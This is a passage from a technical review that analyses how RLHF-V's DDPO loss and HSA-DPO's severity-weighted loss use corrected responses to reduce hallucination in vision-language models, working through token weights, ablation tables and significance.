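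These percentages describe the weight within one response, so they understate how much both losses focus on the errors. Each loss depends on the difference between two responses, where shared words mostly cancel. If the annotator replaces the 10 wrong tokens with 10 right ones, both responses have $N = 120$ and every shared token has the same weight in each, so the words before the first edit still cancel exactly.

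Suppose that 20 of the shared tokens come before the first edit and 50 after it, and that training has opened a difference of 0.5 between the two copies at each corrected position and 0.02 at each later shared token. In plain DPO the gap is $10 \times 0.5 + 50 \times 0.02 = 6$, and the corrected tokens account for 83% of it. In DDPO the gap before dividing by $N$ is $25 + 1 = 26$, and their share is 96%. With these invented numbers, the corrected tokens dominate mostly because of the form of the data, and the weighting reduces the shared tokens' share from 17% to 4%. Weighting would matter more in pairs where the shared text after an edit differs more in probability between the two copies.

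Dividing by $N$ also changes the meaning of $\beta$. In the earlier DPO example, a gap of 5 with $\beta = 0.5$ gave a loss of 0.08. Dividing that gap by 120 gives a loss of 0.68. For a pair with 10 replaced tokens, ignoring the later shared words, reducing the loss to 0.47 requires an average gap per corrected position of 0.1 in plain DPO and 2.4 in DDPO. A gap of 0.1 means the correct token has become about 1.1 times as likely relative to the wrong one as it was before training, and a gap of 2.4 means about 11 times.

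At the same $\beta$, DDPO therefore constrains the model to stay near its starting point much less tightly. This makes the two losses hard to compare at equal $\beta$, since a difference in results could come from the heavier weight on corrections or from the looser constraint.

DDPO also departs from the theory behind DPO. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one reward, regardless of which response it is paired with. A DDPO score depends on the pair, because the correction determines which tokens count five times. If one annotator corrects only the cats in the kitchen response and another also corrects the kettle, the same original response gets two different scores. The weighted average is also no longer the log-probability of a response, so the exact solution that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive the DPO loss does not apply. DDPO may still work well, but the evidence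 for that has to come from experiments.

### When a correction deletes words

Replacing 10 tokens with 10 others is the convenient case. If a response describes a toaster that isn't in the image, and no other object is in its place, the annotator may delete the description. If the original response has 80 tokens and 10 of them describe the toaster, the edited copy has 70 tokens, all unchanged.

In plain DPO, the terms for the words before the deletion again cancel exactly. The loss lowers the probability of the 10 tokens about the toaster and favors whatever follows the cut in the edited copy. If the original said "a saucepan stands on the stove, next to a toaster" and the edit ends the sentence after "stove", the model learns to prefer a full stop there to a comma. That is right for this image, but if many corrections are deletions, the model might learn to end its sentences early in general.

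In DDPO, the two responses now have different normalizers. The original has $N_l = 70 + 5 \times 10 = 120$, while the edited copy has $N_w = 70$. A shared token before the deletion has the same $\delta_i$ in both copies, but its contribution to the gap is no longer zero:

$$\frac{\delta_i}{70} - \frac{\delta_i}{120} = \frac{\delta_i}{168}.$$

The loss now pushes up each of these shared tokens. Shared tokens after the deletion get about the same push, as long as the change of context makes little difference to them. The weight of 1/168 on each shared token is a seventh of the 5/120, or 1/24, on each deleted token. But there are seven times as many shared tokens, so the total push up on them equals the total push down on the deleted toaster tokens. These totals must match because the weights in each response sum to one, so any weight on the deleted tokens reappears, with the opposite sign,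 on the tokens that remain.

The same calculation covers other edits. With $c_w$ and $c_l$ as the numbers of corrected tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, the net weight on a shared token before the first edit is

$$\frac{1}{N_w} - \frac{1}{N_l} = \frac{\gamma\,(c_l - c_w)}{N_w N_l}.$$

The table applies this to a response with 70 unchanged tokens.

| Edit | $N$ of rejected response | $N$ of preferred response | Net weight on each shared token |
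|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 10 tokens with 10 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Replace 10 tokens with 14 | 120 | 140 | −1/840 |
| Delete 10 tokens | 120 | 70 | +1/168 |
| Insert 10 tokens | 70 | 120 | −1/168 |

Training therefore raises the probability of the words both versions share when an edit shortens the response, and lowers it when an edit lengthens the response. For example, if an annotator replaces "kettle" with "small steel saucepan", training slightly lowers the probability of "A woman slices bread", even though that phrase is true and appears in both versions.

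When the annotator deletes text, raising the probability of the remaining words may help. The annotator read those words and kept them, so most should be true, and raising their probability resembles ordinary fine-tuning on a checked description. This also counters a known weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely.

However, the push also weakens credit assignment, which the corrections were meant to improve. In the toaster example, raising the log-probability of every shared token by 0.1 reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering that of every deleted token by 0.1. The model can therefore reduce its loss on this pair by becoming more confident in wording it already used, without learning anything about toasters. Simple averaging, with $\gamma = 1$, would have the same effect, but less than a third as strongly, since $1/70 - 1/80 = 1/560$.

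How much this matters in RLHF-V depends on how often the annotators deleted or lengthened text. Yu and colleagues report the types of error but not the types of edit. Object errors are the largest group and the most natural to fix by deletion, so deletions are probably not rare. The effects of shortening and lengthening would partly offset each other over a whole dataset. Using a single $N$ for both responses in a pair would also avoid the problem, since it keeps the weight of 5 and restores the exact cancellation.

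### The released code and data

RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* implements the plain DPO loss in a few lines of code, which need only four numbers per pair, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its two numbers once, before training. The README for the RLHF-V code, *Towards Trustworthy MLLMs via Behavior Alignment from Fine-grained Correctional Human Feedback* (2023), describes this arrangement: the training script downloads the corrections, computes log-probabilities with the starting model and then runs DDPO. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is here a vision-language model.)

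The README does not give the loss formula or specify whether the code divides by $N$. Its example command also doesn't obviously match the paper. The command passes a series of unlabeled values that include 1.1, 0.1, False and True, but not the paper's $\gamma = 5$ or $\beta = 0.5$. The paper's values may be set elsewhere in the code, or the released recipe may differ from the published one.

Omitting the division would change training considerably. A shared token would have a weight of 1 in both copies, so the words before a deletion would cancel exactly and the side effect would disappear. The loss would also flatten much sooner. In the example with 10 replaced tokens, the weighted gap of 26 gives a loss of 0.64 under the published formula with $\beta = 0.5$. Without the division and with $\beta = 0.1$, a common value in DPO, it gives 0.07. Anyone who wants to reproduce RLHF-V should first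 check the loss code for the division and the value of $\beta$.

The paper names Muffin as the source of the responses, but according to the README, training started from a version of Muffin further fine-tuned on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions and answers about images. If the responses came from Muffin before that fine-tuning, even their unedited words were slightly off-policy for the model being trained.

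Yu and colleagues have expanded the dataset since the paper. In December 2023, they added 1,065 corrected responses from LLaVA-13B. In January 2024, they released a larger set of about 5,700 corrections, which includes responses from other models such as Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP. Its images include paintings, landmarks and pictures containing text, as well as everyday scenes. The license allows only non-commercial use. The paper's results come from the original 1,400 responses, so a later system trained on "the RLHF-V dataset" may have used about four times as much data, from a wider range of models.

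## RLHF-V: what its experiments show about data efficiency

Training on about 1,400 corrections made Muffin hallucinate less. Most of that gain came from the corrections themselves rather than from the extra weight DDPO gives them. It is much less clear how many whole-response comparisons a correction is worth. In RLHF-V, 200 corrections did about as well as 2,200 comparisons, but the two datasets differed in more than the kind of feedback, and the test had only 146 responses.

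### Two hundred corrections against 2,200 comparisons

Yu and colleagues trained their model on increasing numbers of corrections, up to the full 1,400, and measured hallucination on MHumanEval, their hand-checked benchmark. They then replaced the corrections with up to 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF. The response-level hallucination rate with 200 corrections was "comparable" to the rate with 2,200 comparisons. They attribute this to less ambiguous labels and more direct feedback on the false spans.

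Yu and colleagues plot these rates without printing the numbers, on an axis marked from 56% to 68%. Muffin scored 74.7%, so the curves presumably start from the version tuned on VQAv2, which scored 65.1%. The full set of corrections lowered the rate to 55.5%, a fall of 14 responses out of 146. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 6 percentage points, more than half of that fall, so matching rates at 200 and 2,200 are weak evidence that the two amounts are equivalent.

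The datasets also differed in several other ways:

| | RLHF-V corrections | LLaVA-RLHF comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | UniMM-Chat conversations and requests for detailed descriptions | Conversations held out from LLaVA's training data |
| Author of the responses | Muffin | A fine-tuned LLaVA, at temperature 0.7 |
| Annotators | People working under four of the paper's authors | Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
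| Task | Correct every hallucination | Pick the response with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if tied |

Most of these differences probably favor the corrections. Many of the correction prompts ask for a detailed description, as do 50 of the 146 test prompts, although Yu and colleagues checked that the instructions did not overlap. Unlike LLaVA's responses, Muffin's were close to on-policy for the model in training. The comparisons have no corrected spans for DDPO to weight, so training on them presumably used plain DPO.

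Sun and colleagues showed their crowdworkers an example with two descriptions of a busy street. One invents vehicles and an Apple store, and the other invents a man with an umbrella. The answer provided with the example marks the second as better because it has fewer errors, so training on that label would reward an invention, as in the kitchen example.

A correction is also more work than a comparison. At 2.65 corrected spans per response, 200 corrected responses contain about 530 corrections. Sun and colleagues paid $0.30 per comparison, and at that rate 2,200 comparisons would cost $660. The 200 corrected responses would be cheaper only if each cost less than $3.30 to correct. That seems achievable for a 64-word response, but Yu and colleagues don't report how much the corrections cost or how long they took.

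### A later test with the same model and loss

Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple removed some of these differences in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024). They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B with plain DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of several datasets, including the enlarged RLHF-V set and VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V had ranked whole responses from 12 models. They measured hallucination with a version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge, GPT-4o, is also given the image. In the table, coverage refers to COCO objects, and helpfulness is the score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

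| Training data | Hallucination score (higher is better) | Coverage (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 68.1 | 80.9 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 comparisons | 3.00 | 68.0 | 83.1 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 comparisons | 2.99 | 66.7 | 90.6 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 corrections | 3.35 | 64.7 | 72.1 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 pairs with inserted errors | 3.33 | 68.7 | 86.7 |
| RLHF-V prompts, model's own responses ranked during training | 3.27 | 68.1 | 79.7 |

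Training on 5,000 corrections reduced hallucination more than training on 80,000 comparisons. It also lowered the model's coverage by 3.4 points and its helpfulness by almost 9 points, which training on the comparisons did not do.

The pairs with inserted errors are the cleanest test of whether small differences between two responses help. Amirloo and colleagues kept VLFeedback's preferred responses and had GPT-4 insert hallucinations into copies of them, which replaced the original rejected responses. The hallucination score improved from 3.00 to 3.33, and coverage and helpfulness didn't fall. So the losses with RLHF-V probably come from something in its data other than the small differences, such as Muffin's rather brief style.

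The last row of the table suggests that RLHF-V's prompts and images matter too. In that experiment, LLaVA-1.6-7B wrote new responses to them throughout training, and a larger LLaVA model ranked the responses in pairs. This gave nearly the same hallucination score as the human corrections, without the loss of coverage. The experiment doesn't test annotation efficiency, because the larger model supplied new judgments throughout training. But it does mean that the RLHF-V dataset's advantage can't all be credited to its corrections. All these scores come from 96 questions, so small gaps mean little.

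### Taking the 34.8% apart

RLHF-V reports in its abstract, as its main result, a 34.8% reduction in the base model's hallucination rate. This figure covers only object errors. The share of MHumanEval responses with an object error fell from 33.6% (49 responses) to 21.9% (32 responses). The share with an error of any type fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%.

Both figures use the original Muffin as the baseline, so they include the effect of tuning on VQAv2. We can separate the effects of the steps using the paper's ablations, which test the model with parts of the method left out. The table converts the published percentages to numbers of responses, out of 146 on MHumanEval and 96 on MMHal-Bench.

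| Training | Object errors | Position errors | Number errors | Any error | Any error, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 49 (33.6%) | 24 (16.4%) | 38 (26.0%) | 109 (74.7%) | 66 (68.8%) |
| Tuned on VQAv2 only | 50 (34.3%) | 25 (17.1%) | 25 (17.1%) | 95 (65.1%) | 56 (58.3%) |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 32 (21.9%) | 17 (11.6%) | 17 (11.6%) | 84 (57.5%) | 52 (54.2%) |
| Corrections with DDPO | 32 (21.9%) | 11 (7.5%) | 21 (14.4%) | 81 (55.5%) | 50 (52.1%) |

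In total, 28 fewer responses contain an error. Tuning on VQAv2 accounts for 14 of them, plain DPO on the corrections for 11, and the DDPO weighting for 3. Half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary fine-tuning on short questions with human answers, before any training on the corrections.

Object errors, by contrast, did not fall after tuning on VQAv2. The corrections reduced them by 18 responses, with or without the weighting. The 34.8% is therefore a fair measure of the corrections' effect on object errors, but none of it came from DDPO. Number errors fell by 13 after tuning on VQAv2, perhaps because that dataset contains many counting questions.

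MHumanEval combines the 96 MMHal-Bench questions with 50 detailed descriptions. If the human labels for the questions are the same in both benchmarks, subtraction gives the results for the descriptions. Of the 50, 43 contained an error with Muffin, 39 after tuning on VQAv2, 32 after plain DPO on the corrections and 31 after DDPO. So VQAv2 helped mostly with questions and the corrections mostly with descriptions. The finished model, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat all scored 52.1% on MMHal-Bench.

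Yu and colleagues also tested randomly cropping images during training, a common way to add variety. Cropping can remove an object that the text mentions, which teaches the model to describe things that aren't in the image. With cropping, 87 responses contained an error, compared with 81 without it. Position errors rose from 11 to 20, although object errors fell from 32 to 27. Leaving out cropping made twice as much difference to the overall error rate as DDPO's weighting did.

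### Which differences are larger than chance

Yu and colleagues conclude from the ablation that DDPO makes better use of the corrections than plain DPO. The evidence is a net difference of three responses on MHumanEval and two on MMHal-Bench, and the two may be among the three. DDPO also produced 6 fewer position errors but 4 more number errors. Even in the most favorable case, where DDPO fixed exactly three responses and spoiled none, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.

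The next table shows a rough test of the main differences on MHumanEval. The test treats two models' responses as independent samples, but both models answered the same prompts, so the real sampling uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.

| Comparison | Fewer responses with an error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin to finished model, any error | 28 | 3.5 |
| VQAv2 tuning to finished model, object errors | 18 | 2.4 |
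| VQAv2 tuning to finished model, any error | 14 | 1.7 |
| Plain DPO to DDPO, any error | 3 | 0.4 |

The improvement from the whole recipe is well beyond chance. The corrections probably also reduce object errors and, less certainly, errors of all types. The benefit of the DDPO weighting is not distinguishable from zero. These conclusions don't account for variation between training runs, which could easily move a result by a few responses.

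Object HalBench, with 300 images, provides stronger evidence for the recipe as a whole. The response-level hallucination rate fell from 50.5% for Muffin to 12.2% for RLHF-V, and the mention-level rate fell from 24.5% to 7.5%. But the published ablations don't include this benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from VQAv2, the corrections or the weighting.

### Smaller gains on other models

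Yu and colleagues also applied their data and method to LLaVA. This reduced the number of hallucinated spans by 13.8% and the hallucination rate by 5.9%, both in relative terms. LLaVA's hallucination rate on MHumanEval was 80.8%, so a 5.9% reduction would mean about seven fewer responses with hallucinations. On Muffin, the corrections led to a 15% reduction in the hallucination rate that remained after VQAv2 tuning.

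The benchmark may explain part of the gap. Two-thirds of MHumanEval consists of the MMHal-Bench questions, which Sun and colleagues selected to be hard for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA. The other third is descriptions, and the same subtraction as before suggests that all 50 that LLaVA wrote contained an error. A description with four errors still counts as hallucinated after training removes three, which would explain why the number of false spans fell more than the hallucination rate. Another likely reason for the gap is that corrections of Muffin's text are off-policy for LLaVA, a problem that Yang and colleagues address.

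The paper also mentions OmniLMM-12B, a stronger model built with the same approach, which had a mention-level hallucination rate of 4.5% on Object HalBench. Without a figure for the same model before the corrections, it is hard to tell how much they helped.

Later tests also found modest gains. In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared plain DPO on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs with the RLHF-V method on LLaVA-1.5. The table shows how many of the 96 MMHal-Bench answers contained a hallucination, and the F1 score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

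| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench errors | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 59 | 74.3 |
| | Plain DPO | 56 | 82.1 |
| | RLHF-V | 58 | 78.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 51 | 73.1 |
| | Plain DPO | 49 | 86.9 |
| | RLHF-V | 50 | 82.3 |

Plain DPO did better than RLHF-V on AMBER at both model sizes, and the two differed by only one or two answers on MMHal-Bench. On HallusionBench, which includes questions about manually altered images, RLHF-V was ahead at 7 billion parameters and plain DPO at 13 billion. Gu and colleagues were promoting their own method and had little reason to tune RLHF-V carefully, so I would not take this as proof that the weighting hurts. Still, these results don't show the advantage that Yu and colleagues claimed for the weighting.

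The pairs helped a stronger model even less. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on them with plain DPO, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 29.0% to 28.1%, a difference of about one answer, and its AMBER F1 stayed at 90.0. Their own loss lowered the rate to 18.8% with the same pairs, so the model could still learn something useful from the data. But not every model trained on these corrections can be expected to gain as much as Muffin did.

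### Objects that belong in the scene

Yu and colleagues tested several models in four kinds of scene for over-generalization, their term for hallucinating objects that are typical of a scene. GPT-4V, for example, tended to do this in living rooms. The table gives each model's hallucination rate for the ten most frequent objects in each scene, first over all images and then over images of that scene.

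| Scene | RLHF-V (%) | GPT-4V (%) | LLaVA-1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living room | 5.5 → 8.0 | 8.2 → 19.4 | 25.2 → 41.8 |
| Kitchen | 3.8 → 5.9 | 4.6 → 5.7 | 18.9 → 23.9 |
| Bathroom | 4.1 → 4.0 | 5.9 → 13.3 | 22.4 → 30.4 |
| Street | 2.3 → 4.6 | 4.2 → 4.6 | 20.6 → 28.0 |
| Average rise, in points | 1.7 | 5.0 | 9.2 |

RLHF-V's hallucination rate rose least on average, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than GPT-4V. Its rate rose less than GPT-4V's in living room and bathroom scenes, but GPT-4V had the smaller rise in kitchen and street scenes, where the two models hallucinated about equally often.

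RLHF-V's low starting hallucination rates also limit how many points they can rise. Its rate for street objects doubled in street scenes, while LLaVA-1.5's rose by about a third. The four scenes are subsets of only 300 images, so the figures for any single scene are uncertain. The test also leaves out Muffin and its VQAv2-tuned version, so it can't show whether the corrections caused the robustness. It does show that RLHF-V hallucinated common objects far less often than LLaVA-1.5 in every scene.

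### GPT-4V mentioned twice as many objects

Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as RLHF-V. They attribute this mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model. For one kitchen photograph, RLHF-V wrote three sentences about the walls, cabinets, island, stove and sink. GPT-4V also described the floor, the lights and a trash bin, but it included an exhaust hood and a bottle that were not in the photograph.

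This affects how to interpret the claim that RLHF-V was about as trustworthy as GPT-4V on Object HalBench, where 7.5% of RLHF-V's object mentions and 7.3% of GPT-4V's were hallucinated. If the ratio of 2.1 holds there, GPT-4V mentions about 195 real objects and 15 false ones for every 92 real and 8 false ones that RLHF-V mentions, so it makes about twice as many errors but also gives about twice as much correct information.

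Yu and colleagues tried to make RLHF-V's responses more detailed by fine-tuning it on 1,200 descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but its hallucination rate on MHumanEval rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, slightly above Muffin's. They attribute the rise to details in the descriptions that the model couldn't perceive, which taught it to guess. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for another preference-training method. A stricter rule for choosing pairs, which considered how many claims a response covered, raised coverage on AMBER from 50.2% to 57.8% but also raised the hallucination rate from 10.3% to 25.9%. The rule also discarded about half of the training pairs, which may have contributed.

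RLHF-V may therefore hallucinate less partly because its responses contain less information. Yu and colleagues state that the method does not sacrifice helpfulness, and its LLaVA-Bench score for conversation did rise from 89.3 to 93.1. But its scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning. RLHF-V's coverage on AMBER is also low compared with that of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF, which covered 52.3% of annotated objects but hallucinated in 38.6% of responses, according to *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025). The experiment with 200 corrections and 2,200 comparisons counted only errors, so some of the corrections' apparent efficiency could come from descriptions that mention fewer objects.

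## HSA-DPO: a trained detector finds the errors and a model rewrites them

HSA-DPO produces correction pairs without human annotators. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-4V label the errors in several thousand responses. They trained an open model on those labels to detect errors, then had another open model rewrite the sentences the detector flagged. Training on about 8,000 of the resulting pairs cut LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 46.3% to 5.3%. The name, short for hallucination severity-aware DPO, refers to a loss meant to penalize serious errors more. Most of the gain seems to depend on the detector, and there is little evidence that the severity weighting helps.

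### From GPT-4's labels to correction pairs

The first version of the paper describes 6,000 labeled responses. Of these, 5,000 are the model's descriptions, before training, of images from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects, their attributes and their relations. The other 1,000 are answers to questions that require some reasoning about a picture.

GPT-4 checked the descriptions without seeing the images. It read each description beside a text version of the Visual Genome annotations. GPT-4V checked the reasoning answers against the images themselves. Both models worked sentence by sentence and gave each error a type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity score:

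- 1, minor: a small detail that hardly affects the overall picture.
- 2, moderate: a noticeable mistake that leaves the scene understandable.
- 3, major: an invention or error that changes the viewer's understanding of the scene.

In the kitchen response, "A kettle stands on the stove" might get the type "object", the reason "the stove holds a saucepan" and a score of 1. Because GPT-4 checks responses against annotations, it may flag a real object that nobody annotated. A detector trained on such labels could learn to flag true but obscure details.

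The detector is a version of InternVL, an open vision-language model with about 40 billion parameters. Xiao and colleagues trained it to read a sentence and write out any error, the reason and the severity. They found that the ratio of correct to faulty sentences in the training data mattered a good deal, and settled on 1.2 to 1. In *Beyond Seeing* (2026), Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad counted 16,143 records in the released labels, 7,643 of them with hallucinations.

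In the last step, LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrites the sentences that the detector flags. The released data contains 8,386 of these correction pairs. The pipeline no longer needs GPT-4 at this stage, so making more pairs takes only computing time. The paper also includes a table of annotation times and prices.

The first version of the paper lists a different rewriter, LLaVA-1.6-34B, and a different severity formula but reports the same main results, so it is unclear which rewriter and formula produced them. The rewriter matters because a larger model's wording is more likely to be off-policy for the 13-billion-parameter model being trained, which is the problem OPA-DPO addresses.

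### How often the detector is wrong

On MHaluBench, a public test of hallucination detectors, the detector reached an average F1 of 85.5% on single claims. The best GPT-4V system, which also used external vision tools, reached 81.6%.

Xiao and colleagues built a second test from 150 text segments that people had labeled. The published rates imply that 81 of them contained an error. The detector caught 72 of these and wrongly flagged 10 of the 69 correct segments. GPT-4V, with two examples in its prompt, caught 80 but flagged 54 of the correct ones. The detector probably did better than GPT-4V because GPT-4 could read human annotations when it produced most of the detector's training labels. The detector was less reliable at naming the type of error, with 74.3% accuracy.

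In ordinary responses, where most sentences are correct, false alarms would make up more of what the detector flags. If 25 of every 100 sentences contain an error, then at the rates above the detector would flag about 22 of them, along with 11 of the 75 correct sentences. A third of the sentences that reach the rewriter would then already be correct. If the rewriter changes them anyway, training penalizes true statements. Missed errors do less harm, because they stay in both the original and the rewritten response and mostly cancel in plain DPO.

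Alqahtani and colleagues checked the finished pairs with two other AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini. They kept a pair if either judge found the rewrite clearly better grounded in the image. The judges rejected 7% of the pairs, or 15% when the prompt included two worked examples, so the result depends heavily on the prompt. No person checked the verdicts. They also told the judges not to reject a rewrite merely for being shorter, so these rates are weak evidence of how much detail the rewrites lost.

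### One severity weight per response

The loss uses the average severity of a response's sentences, with a score of 0 for each correct sentence. For a rejected response with $n$ sentences and scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the weight and the loss are

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HSA}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - S\,\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

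$S$ multiplies the whole term for the rejected response, so every token in that response gets the same weight, whether or not it belongs to the error. The detector identifies which sentences are wrong and how severe each error is, but the loss reduces this to a single number.

Suppose a model writes five sentences about the kitchen, and one describes a man at the table who isn't there. The detector scores that sentence 3 and the others 0, so $S = 3/5 = 0.6$. Plain DPO corresponds to $S = 1$, so HSA-DPO, which is meant to focus on major errors, penalizes this response less than plain DPO would. It penalizes a response more than plain DPO only when the severity scores add up to more than the number of sentences.

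| Rejected response | Weight $S$ |
|---|---|
| Five sentences, one with a minor error | 0.2 |
| Five sentences, one with a major error | 0.6 |
| Five sentences, three with minor errors | 0.6 |
| One sentence, with a minor error | 1.0 |
| Two sentences, one with a major error | 1.5 |

The weights follow the stated aim when responses are the same length and have one error each, since a major error counts three times as much as a minor one. They may not when lengths differ. For example, a minor error in a one-sentence answer gets more weight than an invented man in a five-sentence description. Within a single response, the weighting can't favor a major error over a minor one.

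The weight also breaks the cancellation that makes correction pairs useful. Each token before the first edit now contributes $\delta_i - S\delta_i = (1-S)\,\delta_i$ to the gap, where in plain DPO it contributes zero. The earlier pair has 70 shared tokens and 10 replaced ones. If the shared tokens after the edit behave like those before it, then with $S = 0.6$ the shared tokens get a total upward push of 28, the corrected words an upward push of 10, and the wrong words a downward push of 6. With $S = 1.5$, the shared tokens get a downward push of 35, more than twice the downward push of 15 on the wrong words.

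So for mild errors, training is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the rewritten response, while for severe ones it makes the correct sentences less likely along with the false ones. DDPO has a similar side effect only when an edit changes the length, but in HSA-DPO it occurs whenever the average severity differs from 1. The effect may be modest in practice, because GPT-4V gave LLaVA-1.5-13B's responses an average severity of 0.80, which suggests that many weights are fairly close to 1.

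Another difficulty arises late in training. A larger weight $S$ gives severe cases a stronger push at first, but a smaller change in log-probability is then enough to reach the same loss. For example, if only the rejected response's log-probability changes and $\beta = 0.1$, it must fall by 8.3 to bring the loss down to 0.47 when $S = 0.6$, by 5 when $S = 1$ and by 2.5 when $S = 2$.

### Little sign that the weight helps

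Without the severity weight, the hallucination rate rose from 5.3% to 6.7% on Object HalBench and from 13.4% to 15.5% on AMBER. These differences are about 4 responses in 300 and 21 in 1,004. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent samples, the differences are 0.7 and 1.3 standard errors, so chance could account for both. Plain DPO on the same kind of pairs achieved nearly all of the reduction.

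Alqahtani and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B in November 2026. Their runs with plain DPO and HSA-DPO used the same 8,386 released pairs and the same training settings. The other two runs used pairs that had passed the AI judges, some after repair, and a different loss that requires a larger gap between the two responses at higher severity.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench, responses with an error (%) | AMBER, responses with an error (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
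|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| Plain DPO | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.0 | 25.1 | 50.0 |
| Severity margin, judges without examples | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Severity margin, judges with two examples | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 |

Plain DPO and HSA-DPO differ by about one response on each benchmark. We can't learn much from the severity margin, because even the highest severity strengthens the initial push by only about 2.5%. But the two margin runs help gauge noise. They used the same loss and sets of similar size, yet they differ by 4.3 points on Object HalBench, three times the benefit Xiao and colleagues found for severity weighting.

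The rerun, which used a smaller model and trained for one epoch instead of two, also reduced hallucination on Object HalBench by only 15 points, compared with 41 in the original. The severity weight may matter only after longer training, but no published result shows that.

Weighting by severity could still work with a better formula. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the same form of loss but averaged severity over only the faulty sentences, so correct sentences no longer dilute it. It also measured severity differently, by asking the model being trained whether its own sentence was wrong. An error the model recognized at once scored 0.5, one it recognized after reading GPT-4V's explanation scored 1, and one it still missed scored 1.5. The score rises further if a sentence has several types of error or an object error.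 An invented man that the model still fails to recognize as an error after reading the explanation would get a weight of 1.8, however long the response.

With this weight, the share of captions with a false object fell from 5.6% to 4.5%, and the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination fell from 49% to 44%. Both improvements are small, and the second amounts to about five answers. Xu and colleagues don't report coverage, and their weight still applies to every token of the rejected response.

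Severity weighting is meant to make the remaining errors less serious, but neither hallucination rate measures this. Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-4V score severity from 0 to 3. The average fell from 0.80 for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 0.62 after HSA-DPO, while the responses became 19% shorter. This 22% drop in severity is much smaller than the improvement in either hallucination rate. The first version of the paper reports no severity score for plain DPO, so the effect of the weighting on severity is unknown.

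### Fine feedback, coarse feedback and coverage

The ablation with the most bearing on span-level correction replaced the fine-grained feedback with coarse feedback.

| Version | Object HalBench, responses with an error (%) | AMBER, responses with an error (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| Coarse feedback | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 |
| Fine feedback, no severity weight | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 |
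| Full HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 |

(The first version of the paper puts the full method's reductions at 76.3% and 36.1%, but these figures imply 89% and 63%.)

Fine feedback left far fewer responses with errors than coarse feedback did, and the gap is much too large to be due to chance. However, the model with coarse feedback covered 6.3 points more of the annotated objects. It hallucinated less than untrained LLaVA-1.5 while mentioning more of what was in the image, so its improvement can't come from saying less. The full method lost 3.7 points of coverage, so some of its improvement may well come from saying less.

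Lee did not test HSA-DPO, but the AMBER results for other trained models suggest how large this effect could be. Stopping the base model early reproduced 20% of RLAIF-V's reduction in false mentions and 64% of CHAIR-DPO's. RLAIF-V had lost 1.8 points of coverage and CHAIR-DPO had lost 5.2. Longer answers would probably not bring the missing objects back. When Lee made three such models keep writing, they regained at most 9% of their lost coverage on COCO images, because nearly all the added mentions repeated objects already named.

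The ablation isolates the effect of the kind of feedback only if both runs used the same number of pairs, drawn from the same responses. The scores don't show whether they did, and the number of pairs matters a lot. When Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the fine-grained dataset, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench kept falling up to 8,000 pairs. Only at that size did the model beat GPT-4V, which hallucinated in 13.6% of responses and 7.3% of object mentions. A coarse dataset of a few thousand pairs could therefore score 17.0% partly because it was small. The rise in coverage also suggests that the coarse dataset's preferred responses named more objects than LLaVA's own, so the runs may have differed in content as well as in feedback.

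Silkie, a version of Qwen-VL-Chat trained on 80,000 comparisons made by GPT-4V, shows a similar pattern. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 36.0% to 25.3%, and its coverage on AMBER rose from 53.2% to 55.8%. Judging whole responses can reward a description for including more, whereas a detector only identifies things to remove or change.

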